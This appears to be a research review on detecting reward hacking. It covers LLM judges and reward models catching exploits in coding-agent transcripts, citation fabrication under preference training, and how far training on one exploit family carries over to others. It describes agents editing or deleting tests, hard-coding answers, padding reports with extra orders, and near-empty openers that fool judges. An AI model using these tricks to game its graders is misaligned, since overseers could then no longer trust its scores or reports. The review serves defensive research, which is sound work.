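Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (January 2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on longer material. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 synthetic conversations between users and coding agents, with an average of 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of exploit, after searching the web for real incidents. The researchers instructed it to write exploits that emerged gradually and took critical thinking to find. It also wrote benign conversations that took some effort to recognise as harmless. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81% of them, leaving 268 with exploits and 249 without.

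GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, scoring 45% when it judged each conversation alone and 63% when it judged them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the detection rate, but it is a macro F1 score rather than the share of exploits found. It averages how well the judge identifies exploits and how well it identifies benign conversations. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly split. A judge can score lower than that by rarely flagging conversations as exploits. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged a benign conversation but missed most of the exploits.

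Comparison probably helped because the judge could see from the other conversations what ordinary work looked like. Judges also identified exploits better when more of the group was benign. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, which is closer to the harder condition of judging a conversation alone. A developer who uses a language model as judge could instead show it several of the policy's attempts at once, which is the setup the group test was meant to imitate.

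The model judges also did worse on semantic exploits, which depend on intent and context, than on syntactic ones, such as changing a test. Once a judge had detected an exploit, its score for naming the right type was 0.6 to 0.95 for syntactic categories and 0 to 0.4 for semantic ones, such as leaked information or misuse of tools. This score covers only detected exploits, so it doesn't directly show how many semantic exploits the judges missed. People did well on both kinds.

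Many of these errors have causes other than missing evidence. When Deshpande and colleagues read the judges' reasoning, they found that judges often cleared an exploit because the user in the conversation had accepted the work. Judges also tended to excuse agents that were open about a shortcut, and to treat worthless solutions as poor engineering rather than as exploits.

Newer judges seem stronger, although the measures differ. Quan and colleagues combined TRACE with MALT, another set of agent transcripts, and tested mostly inexpensive models from 2025 and 2026. On the combined set, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached an AUC of 0.90 and Qwen 3.5 Flash reached 0.88. Both reached 0.98 on four other sources. At a fixed threshold, detection rates for the four strongest judges with full results were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT than on the other sources. The cause of this gap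 is unclear because the transcripts differ in length, task and labelling as well as in their exploits.

The same experiments show that a developer can easily remove useful evidence. On a fixed set of 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.98 with full transcripts and 0.96 when it first picked out suspicious excerpts and judged only those. When a weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, chose the excerpts, the AUC fell to 0.88.

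Kezendirane found an even clearer case of a judge misclassifying runs despite having the evidence. In 25 scripted runs, the agent added orders from outside the task to its report and completed them, which raised the share of orders marked complete without finishing the required work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the full log and usually described the extra work correctly, but it flagged none of the runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures, but its explanations falsely described the agent as removing required orders. When Kezendirane added a structured list of state changes, the Llama model also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures, which shows that extra evidence can make a weak grader worse. All 25 exploits came from one script, so the exact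 rates may not apply elsewhere.

A simple program with access to the log may be enough to detect exploits that developers already know about. Kezendirane's two-rule check caught all 14 known exploit attempts in one set of real agent runs and flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini caught nine of the attempts in its main test on the same runs and also flagged one honest failure.

### Invented citations and preference training

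If graders reward citations without checking them, preference training could teach policies to invent more citations. Naboulsi tested several predictions of this idea in a study published in November 2026, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before any model answered a question. Of the 900 questions, a third had well-known works as correct citations, a third had obscure works cited only 2 to 49 times, and a third had no correct citation.

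Three series of open models answered the questions. Each series included a version from before post-training, one fine-tuned on example answers, one that had also gone through preference training, and the final release. Every version answered each question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

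Based on reward hacking, Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most steeply on questions about obscure works. These questions have an honest answer, but the model is unlikely to have learned it and so may invent one. Fabrication did rise steeply on these questions, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. With three more models included, the rise was slightly less steep for obscure works than for well-known ones.

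Asking post-trained models for citations raised their estimated fabrication rate from 34% to 74%, while asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%. Length alone therefore can't explain the increase from asking for citations, but the models could simply have been following the request.

Most of the increase also came before preference training, so preference training can't have caused it. Compared with the original models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 17 times as high after preference training, and no higher in the final release. Preference training may have added to the problem, since the average number of citations per answer rose from about 0.85 to 1.36 during it.

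The small preference model favoured post-trained output 86% of the time, but only 52% when Naboulsi compared answers with equal numbers of citations. Of those 904 pairs, 856 were ties, so there is little evidence on whether plausible names and venues would sway such a model. The result gives some support to the narrow claim that a grader rewarding the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but it doesn't show that the reward models used to train these policies did so.

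Naboulsi's own measurements also depended on access to evidence. On 50 hand-labelled citations, database searches alone gave the right label 46% of the time, and adding a language model with web search raised this to 96%. Calling every citation real would have scored 88%, because most of them were. On a harder sample of 150, the combined method had a weighted accuracy of 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. Naboulsi labelled all of these citations alone, so the exact fabrication rates are less certain than the large differences between models and prompts.

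### Training on faults the grader cannot see

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on pairs in which an honest answer is labeled better than one with an invented citation. The labels are correct, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response, and it has no stored information about the cited works. Training will still adjust its weights to fit whatever other differences the responses happen to have.

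For example, suppose the two responses in each of 1,000 such pairs differ by one citation, and the fabricated answer has the extra citation in 600 pairs and the honest answer in 400. If the number of citations is the only feature the reward model can use, the loss is lowest when each citation lowers the score by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. The model then ranks 60% of the pairs correctly, which is better than chance. But if it compares two honest answers that are equally good except that one has five real citations and the other has one, it gives the first only a 16% chance of being preferred. A policy trained on these scores would learn to cite less, whether or not its citations were real.

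If the fabricated answers had fewer citations, the same process would teach the reward model to favour long reference lists. Existing graders react to citations they can't check, and in different directions. In the larger dataset that Hou and colleagues analysed, the judge trained as a reward model penalised a one-standard-deviation lead in citations by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the experts, who could open the sources. All four language-model judges also favoured varied sources more strongly than the experts did. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) found that adding a citation, whether real or fabricated, made seven language models hallucinate (produce false or unsupported output) more often when they assessed claims.

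Matching surface quality more closely helps only when the grader can detect the fault, because it removes these misleading cues without supplying the missing evidence. If a surface-only classifier can't separate the pairs, and the reward model has no sources and no relevant knowledge, it can't learn anything from the pairs that applies to new responses.

The developer should therefore put the evidence in the reward model's input, both in training and when it scores the policy. In the reading-programme example, the prompt already includes the two trial reports, so the reward model can detect that neither mentions Harmon. For an open question, a search program could attach the closest catalogue record to each citation, or a note that it found none. A coding grader could receive the visible tests, the agent's file changes and the results of hidden tests, as long as the policy never sees the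 hidden tests.

The training data also needs honest answers with citations that the search program fails to find. Naboulsi's database searches could neither confirm nor rule out 35% of the citations. If failed searches appear only with rejected answers, the reward model will again learn to penalise obscure work. Pairs with no usable evidence are better left out.

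## Why might training on some exploits leave others unpenalized?

A reward model learns from a preference pair mainly through the differences between the two responses. Training on invented citations may therefore not lower the scores of copied essays or programs that game their tests, unless the model represents all three as examples of the same fault. The most closely related experiments used older, smaller language classifiers, and in some of them, training on edited examples made the model worse at handling kinds of edits it hadn't seen.

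### Three features and one kind of pair

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reward model computes its score from three features:

$$r = w_s \cdot \text{sourcing} + w_o \cdot \text{originality} + w_g \cdot \text{generality}$$

Sourcing is 1 if the cited evidence exists, originality is 1 if work presented as new really is new, and generality is 1 if the code handles more than the tested inputs. Training on ordinary preference data has left the weight on each at 0.2.

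A developer now adds pairs in which the rejected response differs from the preferred one only by an invented citation. The preferred response has features (1, 1, 1) and the rejected one (0, 1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0, 0). The Bradley-Terry update to the weights is the step size times (1 − P) times this difference, where P is the probability the model assigns to the preferred response being better. With a step size of 1 and P = σ(0.2) = 0.55, the first step raises the weight on sourcing to 0.65 and leaves the other two at 0.2. After enough steps, the weight on sourcing reaches 3 and P reaches 0.95.

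A pair with a copied response and an original one differs only in originality, so the model still gives the original a 55% chance of being preferred, as it did before the extra training. The same goes for a test-gamed function. The model learns nothing about copying from a well-matched training pair for the same reason it learns nothing about length, which is that both cancel out.

A feature can lose influence even if its weight doesn't change. Suppose sourcing ranges from 0 to 1, and an original essay has a sourcing value of 0.9 while a copied one has a value of 1. Before the extra training, the original scored 0.38 and the copy 0.20. Afterwards the original scores 2.9 and the copy 3.0, because the copy's small advantage in sourcing now adds more to the score than originality does.

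Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result for linear reward models. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the difference in features within pair i, ŵ the learned weights and w* the true ones. With n pairs and d features, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for some constant C:

$$\sqrt{(\hat{w}-w^*)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\hat{w}-w^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

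For the fabricated pairs alone, the matrix Σ has a 1 in the entry for sourcing and zeros everywhere else, so the left side is the error in the weight on sourcing. Adding more of these pairs would shrink that error but would not guarantee anything about the weights on originality or generality.

The same mathematics suggests which pair to collect next. Zhu and colleagues propose looking for the difference x that past data covers worst, which is the one with the largest value of

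$$\sqrt{x^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x}$$

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.01, another fabricated pair has a value of about 1 and a copied pair has a value of 10. In principle, a developer could calculate this from a reward model's internal representations of candidate pairs, without naming any features. Someone would still have to produce the candidates.

### Updates in a real reward model

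Only the last layer of a real reward model is linear, and its inputs change as the layers below it learn. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, at the last layer, the size of a pair's gradient is still exactly the prediction error, 1 − P, times the distance between the two responses' representations. For the layers below, a similar product is an upper limit on the gradient's size, provided that the representations vary smoothly enough.

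This can weaken training on surface-preserving exploits, which may differ from an honest response by one name or one line of code. If such a pair is a fifth as far apart as an ordinary preference pair, its update to the last layer is a fifth as large for the same error, and the ordinary pairs in the training mix can outweigh it. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the shortest distances and the weakest gradients in the Reasoning category, where a single mistake can separate a right answer from a wrong one. Their remedy, NormBT, weights each pair by the inverse of its distance, relative to a running average. It improved Reasoning accuracy by more than 5% in some settings. NormBT makes the update for a close pair larger without changing its direction, so a feature with equal values in both responses still gets no update at the last layer.

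A reward model can also fail to learn a feature that differs within a pair. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) traces this to cross-entropy loss, the kind of loss used in Bradley-Terry training. Once one feature is enough to classify an example correctly, the example's gradient shrinks, leaving little to train the other features. In a simple demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When a slight shift made the classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, the network ignored the vertical axis, and longer training didn't help. If a developer puts an invented citation and a copied paragraph into the same rejected response, the reward model may learn to detect only the easier fault, since that is enough to rank the pair correctly. It's safer to give each fault its own pairs.

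### Edits that cover only some causal attributes

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines this problem in classifiers. One task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor flips the label of a hypothesis by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions of the hypothesis contain the word "two" but have different labels, so a simple classifier learns from these examples that numbers don't matter. It will then miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

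In their toy model, an edit moves some of an example's features to values typical of the opposite label, and the label flips. If the edits change every causal attribute, the trained model ignores the spurious ones, as intended. If they change only some, the model also gives zero weight to the unedited causal attributes, because these no longer correlate with the label.

Let q be the share of the causal signal that the edits change. On the scale that Joshi and He use, a model trained without edits has a test error of 1/6, measured against the ideal model. With incomplete edits, the error is

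$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{q}{1+q}$$

Edits that cover a quarter of the signal give an error of 0.30, nearly twice that of no augmentation. At three quarters the error drops to 0.07. The break-even point is one half. (The paper gives it as 0.767, but the proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited causal attributes, which exists because both depend on the label.)

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss could be affected less than the toy model's classifiers were. A classifier labels each example separately, so an unedited attribute appears under both labels and its weight falls to zero. In a preference pair, both responses share the attribute, so it cancels out and its weight stays at the value learned from ordinary data. But an attribute can keep its weight and still lose influence, as the example of the two essays shows.

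#### SNLI and BoolQ

Joshi and He then sorted existing human edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on one type at a time. For SNLI, a large inference dataset, each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary examples. "Lexical" edits replace a few words, "insert" edits only add words, and "phrase" edits (the paper's "resemantic" type) replace short phrases. The columns show accuracy in % on test sets built from each type of edit, averaged over five runs:

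| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits helped with lexical edits, but on all five other types it did worse than training on ordinary data. Training on insertions lowered scores on negation by 14 points but raised them by 4 on deletions, which are insertions in reverse. Training on phrase edits transferred best, probably because replacing a phrase includes much of what the narrower types do.

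Some of this harm depended on which examples were in the training sets. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different subsamples, the models trained on lexical edits beat the ordinary baseline on every type. Training on insertions still did harm, with a score of 57.8% on negation against 66.8% for the baseline, but the negation test set has only 80 examples. With a larger training set of 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edits, the worst shortfall on an unseen type was 1.5 points. This is encouraging for developers who mix exploit pairs with ordinary preference data, although constructed pairs made up a larger share of the data in the *HARVE* fine-tuning runs (17% or 25%).

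Results were more hopeful on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where edits made up 683 of the 9,427 training examples. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on every type tested, including from 69.0% to 80.8% on phrase edits and from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered it by two to three points on lexical and phrase edits. Training on narrow edits therefore seems more likely to reduce accuracy on other types. An exploit family like invented citations, where every fault looks much the same, is probably closer to negation than to phrase replacement.

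Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, which raised accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied text. Adding more edits in the same mixture worked less well, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better accuracy on MNLI than the same amount of edited data.

### Edited examples against ordinary ones

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already tested the full collection of human edits. They trained RoBERTa separately on 1,700 original examples, on those examples plus their edited versions (8,300 in all), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On MNLI, the model trained on the combined set did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on the ordinary set of equal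 size. The combined set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

On one challenge set, training on the edited data gave worse results than either alternative, even though the edited data included all 1,700 originals. That set adds a clause containing "not" to each hypothesis without changing whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction. Joshi and He later confirmed that including the edits raised the share of contradictions among examples with negation words. Editors often add "not" to make a true statement false, and a language model asked to plant a fault may similarly keep using the same trick.

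These results are evidence against using edited data as a general substitute for ordinary data. They are weaker evidence against using exploit pairs, because adding ordinary preference pairs instead would provide few examples of well-hidden fabrication, and raters may have mislabelled some of those.

The variety of the edits can matter more than the accuracy of their labels. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 edit MNLI examples, either from instructions and a few demonstrations alone or with added words from related sentences that a trained search model had found. They added about 9,500 edits to the full training set and tested a classifier on HANS, which penalises models that judge by shared words. Accuracy was 68.2% with no edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits and 72.6% with the search-guided ones. GPT-3 used negation about twice as often when unaided as when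 guided. The guided edits led to higher accuracy even though roughly 40% of a hand-checked sample had the wrong label. But accuracy fell to 60.5% when keyword search replaced the trained search model, so outside text doesn't help unless it suggests useful changes. Crome gets varied edits in another way, by choosing new attributes for each question.

### The case for transfer

All three exploit families involve a response that isn't what it appears to be. A large pretrained language model may already represent a feature they share, such as whether a claim has support. If so, training on one family could increase the reward model's weight on that feature and lower the scores of the other two families.

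A change to the linear illustration shows why variety might then matter. Suppose each exploit family changes its own specific feature by 1 and a shared feature by 0.25, and all weights start at zero. Training on k families continues until the honest response leads by 3 points in every training pair. Because every family's pairs add to the weight on the shared feature, the honest response's lead in a family that was missing from the data is

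$$\frac{3k}{k+16}$$

With one family in training, that lead gives the honest response a 54% chance of being preferred. Two families raise this to 58%, and ten raise it to 76%. Adding more pairs from the same family raises the shared and family-specific weights in proportion, so most of the score gap still comes from a feature that unseen exploits don't have.

Studies of truthfulness inside language models provide indirect evidence. They use probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal states whether a statement or answer is correct. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Llama 2 7B. A probe trained on one dataset was 82.3% accurate on new examples from that dataset but 54.4% accurate on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks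 to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with three newer models in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes trained on one set of factual questions worked on similar sets, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets were still much less accurate on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Both studies' results could hold, because six datasets is far fewer than 40 and the two studies used different internal states. A shared feature might exist but be too weak to learn from a handful of tasks, as in the illustration.

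The strength of such a feature may depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, going from plain statements to negated ones is a much smaller change than going from citations to code.

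If the transfer view is right, adding pairs from a new exploit family should improve detection of families still missing from the training data more than adding the same number of pairs from a family already in it. Transfer should also increase with the size of the reward model. Training shouldn't lower the scores of honest responses with the same visible features as the exploits, because a model that has learned to check for support shouldn't penalize a real citation or a quotation the user asked for.

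The view could fail if truth is the wrong shared feature. Every sentence in the copied peat-bog answer is accurate, so a representation of truth can't separate it from the original. The model would need to represent whether the response did what the prompt asked. Beigi and colleagues found some evidence of such a divide between faults. Their detector transferred between flattery and excessive length with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test exploits were gamed code. The model might also have a suitable feature but not use it, because an easier one already ranks the training pairs correctly. And no feature will help if the grader doesn't have the source or test that exposes the exploit.

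More capable models don't necessarily benefit more from edited data, either. In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, the older model BERT scored about the same with human edits as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but the better-trained RoBERTa scored almost four points lower with the edits (70.0% against 73.8%). RoBERTa may already have learned from ordinary examples most of what the edits could teach. Both this study and the one by Huang and colleagues used classifiers far smaller than current reward models and trained them on labelled sentences instead of preference pairs, so their findings remain hypotheses about reward models until they are tested on them.

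If one language model writes the rejected responses for every exploit family, researchers running such experiments could easily mistake a shared writing style for a shared concept. To rule this out, the held-out exploits should come from a different writer or from a policy that found them during training.

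## Do trained reward models reject exploits that were missing from their data?

Reward models trained on exploits usually reject close variants of those exploits, but the benefit tends to shrink as the test exploits differ more from the training data. Searches found no study that trained a reward model on some of the three exploit families and tested it on another.

An exploit missing from the data may be a known trick applied to a new task, a new trick similar to the old ones, a fault that nobody deliberately added, or a trick from a family with no examples in the data. Researchers usually test these cases with prompts and responses chosen in advance. Training a policy against the reward model is a harder test, because the policy's responses can keep changing until one exploits the reward model.

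### Known tricks on new problems

The easiest case is a familiar kind of exploit on a new task. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on 375 programming problems and tested them on 315 others. Three simple detectors that read only the finished files reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 on the new problems. These detectors were monitors, not reward models, and one policy had written all the trajectories under similar prompts, so the training and test data shared a writing style as well as the same kinds of exploits.

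A fourth detector did much worse, with an AUC of 0.82. It scored 0.99 on problems where the policy could edit the tests, and nearly all the cheating there involved editing them. On problems with protected tests it scored 0.50, no better than guessing, although its training data contained more than 15,000 shortcuts of that kind. The detector used 15 features of the files' syntax, none of which recorded whether the program contained inputs or outputs from the visible tests. When Jiang and colleagues added seven features that did, the score on protected tests rose to 0.97. Deleting a test and hard-coding its answer belong to the same family of exploits but leave different traces, so training examples of either one help only if the grader can represent the traces it leaves.

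### Near-empty answers

The clearest test on an actual reward model concerns nearly empty responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge was the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used as a generative reward model. It read a question, a reference answer and a response, then wrote yes or no, which became a reward of 1 or 0. It kept accepting the openers as correct, and some judges also accepted a response that was only a colon.

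To fix this, the researchers started from 160,000 judged responses that an earlier project had released. They picked 20,000 of these examples at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the solver needs to find two sets and then their intersection. The researchers labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the combined data. They called the models Master-RM.

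The test used ten responses that the researchers had kept out of the training data: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows each model's average acceptance rate across the ten, in %. The comparison model was trained from the same 7B base on the same 160,000 examples, but without the added sentences.

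| Dataset | GPT-4o | Comparison model (7B) | Master-RM 7B | Master-RM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (mixed subjects) | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 20.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 17.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

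Master-RM 7B rejected nearly all the empty responses, but so did the comparison model on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, NaturalReasoning, the added sentences cut the error rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. Over all five datasets, the 7B base model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses before any of this training, while the comparison model accepted 1.1% and Master-RM 0.1%. The base model ran with a different prompt, so its figure isn't strictly comparable, but ordinary examples of right and wrong answers probably account for most of the drop.

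The 32B version was less reliable. On NaturalReasoning it accepted six of the ten responses between 4.1% and 5.4% of the time, and it accepted four of those six more often than the much smaller comparison model did. It never accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step", the test phrase most like the sentences it had trained on. It mainly accepted punctuation and single words. This pattern would appear if training transferred only to similar phrases, but there is no 32B model trained without the added sentences to compare it with.

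The extra negatives didn't make the models reject good answers. On 500 ordinary responses that the researchers also judged themselves, Master-RM 7B agreed with their verdicts at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90. The comparison model scored 0.91 and the 32B version scored 0.87.

The gain looks smaller on a wider test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) retested both 7B models with a much larger collection of new near-empty responses. Depending on the dataset, at least one of these responses fooled Master-RM on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions and the comparison model on 2.3% to 10.8%. The paper also retrained three judges, including the comparison model, on such responses. Variety in the training examples mattered far more than their number for one judge and made little difference for the other two.

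None of these responses is polished. A grader can reject all ten test phrases by checking whether the response contains an answer, but that check would not catch a surface-preserving exploit, which always contains one. The same objection applies to most of the text that Adv-RM's search produced.

### From one kind of edit to another

A harder test trains a reward model on one kind of change to the text and tests it on another. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a spurious attribute. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B as a reward model on answers to legal questions from Reddit, then put short statements about identity in front of the answers. The model preferred an answer that began with "I am a woman" to the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. When they added the statement only to the worse answer in each pair, the model's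 accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points.

They then made three copies of every training pair, attached randomly chosen statements to both answers, and left the labels unchanged. This teaches the model that the statements carry no information. To test transfer, they trained one model with statements about race and tested it with statements about gender, and did the reverse with another. Both times, the unfamiliar statements distorted the model's accuracy less than they had without the extra training, but more than in a model trained on the matching statements. The transfer was partial even though the two kinds of statement have nearly the same wording and always come first.

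Tamber and colleagues tested more kinds of change. They trained reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B, each with a different addition to the ordinary training:

- small errors, such as misspelled, repeated or missing words;
- word swaps chosen with the model's own gradients to raise the score;
- slight shifts in the numbers that represent each word inside the model;
- unrelated sentences inserted into the response;
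- paraphrases, which should score about the same as the original.

The final model combined the first four. The training penalised the model whenever a damaged response scored above its undamaged version, except for the paraphrases and the numerical shifts.

The test used 100 prompts from *RewardBench 2*, each with one good answer and three bad ones that every model already ranked correctly. A program edited each bad answer for up to 512 rounds, keeping the changes that raised its score, and succeeded if the bad answer scored higher than the good one. In the test for inserted sentences, the program instead added an unrelated sentence to the good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all. The table gives the program's success rates in %, so lower is better.

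| Added training | Small errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Small errors | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Numerical shifts | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
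| First four combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Every kind of training helped at least slightly against every kind of edit, but the benefit varied widely. Training on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success of small errors by 20 points, while training on small errors lowered the success of gradient-guided swaps by only 7. Inserted sentences were a minor threat to begin with, and only training that included them nearly eliminated it. The search-engine rankers in the same study showed less transfer, and one type became slightly easier to fool with small errors after training on inserted sentences.

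The combined model did best overall and lost little ordinary accuracy (62.9% on average over two preference benchmarks, against 63.3%). Its results also come closest to showing how a model trained on several kinds of edit handles a new one, because its training included no natural-sounding swaps, in which another language model proposes replacements that fit the context. These swaps still succeeded against the combined model 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.3% before. The training had some effect, since the program needed 83 rounds on average instead of 49.

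This column is the most relevant to surface-preserving exploits because natural-sounding swaps damage the surface of a response least. However, success rates near 100% partly reflect how persistently the program tries new swaps. Dozens of swaps may also change what a response says, but the test assumes that the edited answer is still the worse one. Most of the other edits make a response visibly clumsy, so a reward model can learn to resist them by penalising clumsiness. That would not help against a fluent answer with an invented trial.

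### From planted bugs to natural ones

Developers who write exploits on purpose hope that the reward model will also catch faults nobody planted. The best evidence on whether it does comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, describe CriticGPT. The model is from the GPT-4 generation, so its error rates are out of date, but the study's design is still useful. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them, rather than returning a score.

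For most of the training data, contractors took code written by ChatGPT and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.

The main test of transfer used code containing mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to those of human reviewers in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. ChatGPT had received more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time on its usual data. CriticGPT found more of the naturally occurring problems than that version and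 made fewer false claims.

Planted bugs can therefore teach a model to find natural ones, at least in short Python programs. The improvement may come partly from better labels. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse on both kinds, and the researchers suspect this was because contractors often disagreed about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

Before the researchers added a search over several possible critiques, CriticGPT did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. This is direct evidence that training on chosen faults can narrow the range of faults a model reports.

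The search made the critiques more complete, but critiques that mention more problems also contain more false ones. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. Human reviewers who started from its critique fell between CriticGPT and people working alone. A reward model makes a similar mistake when it penalizes an honest response for no reason, so a test of transfer has to measure these false penalties as well as missed exploits.

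McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked such answers down that far only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic flagged. The result still suggests that some of what the critic learned from planted bugs, or already knew from its earlier training, carried over to other kinds of task.

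Somebody had already caught the natural bugs in the main test, and people found them easier to spot than the planted ones. A smaller experiment used harder cases. The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult competition problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

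A reward model might do worse than CriticGPT on the same faults. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to give each program a single score for whether it had been tampered with, which is closer to what a reward model does. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Writing out objections apparently lets a model use knowledge that isn't reflected in a single score.

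### Leaving out one source

Quan and colleagues came closest to testing exploits from an unfamiliar source. They trained a Qwen3.5-4B-based detector on five of six public datasets of cheating and honest behaviour, then tested it on the sixth. They held out each dataset in turn, with three training runs each time.

Training improved the detector on five of the six datasets and raised its average AUC by 0.036, but the changes varied widely. The largest gain was on a set of coding and literary tasks, where the AUC rose from 0.745 to 0.984. On TRACE, the benchmark of long coding conversations, it rose only from 0.716 to 0.742. On School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts each describe a scoring method that a model could game, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

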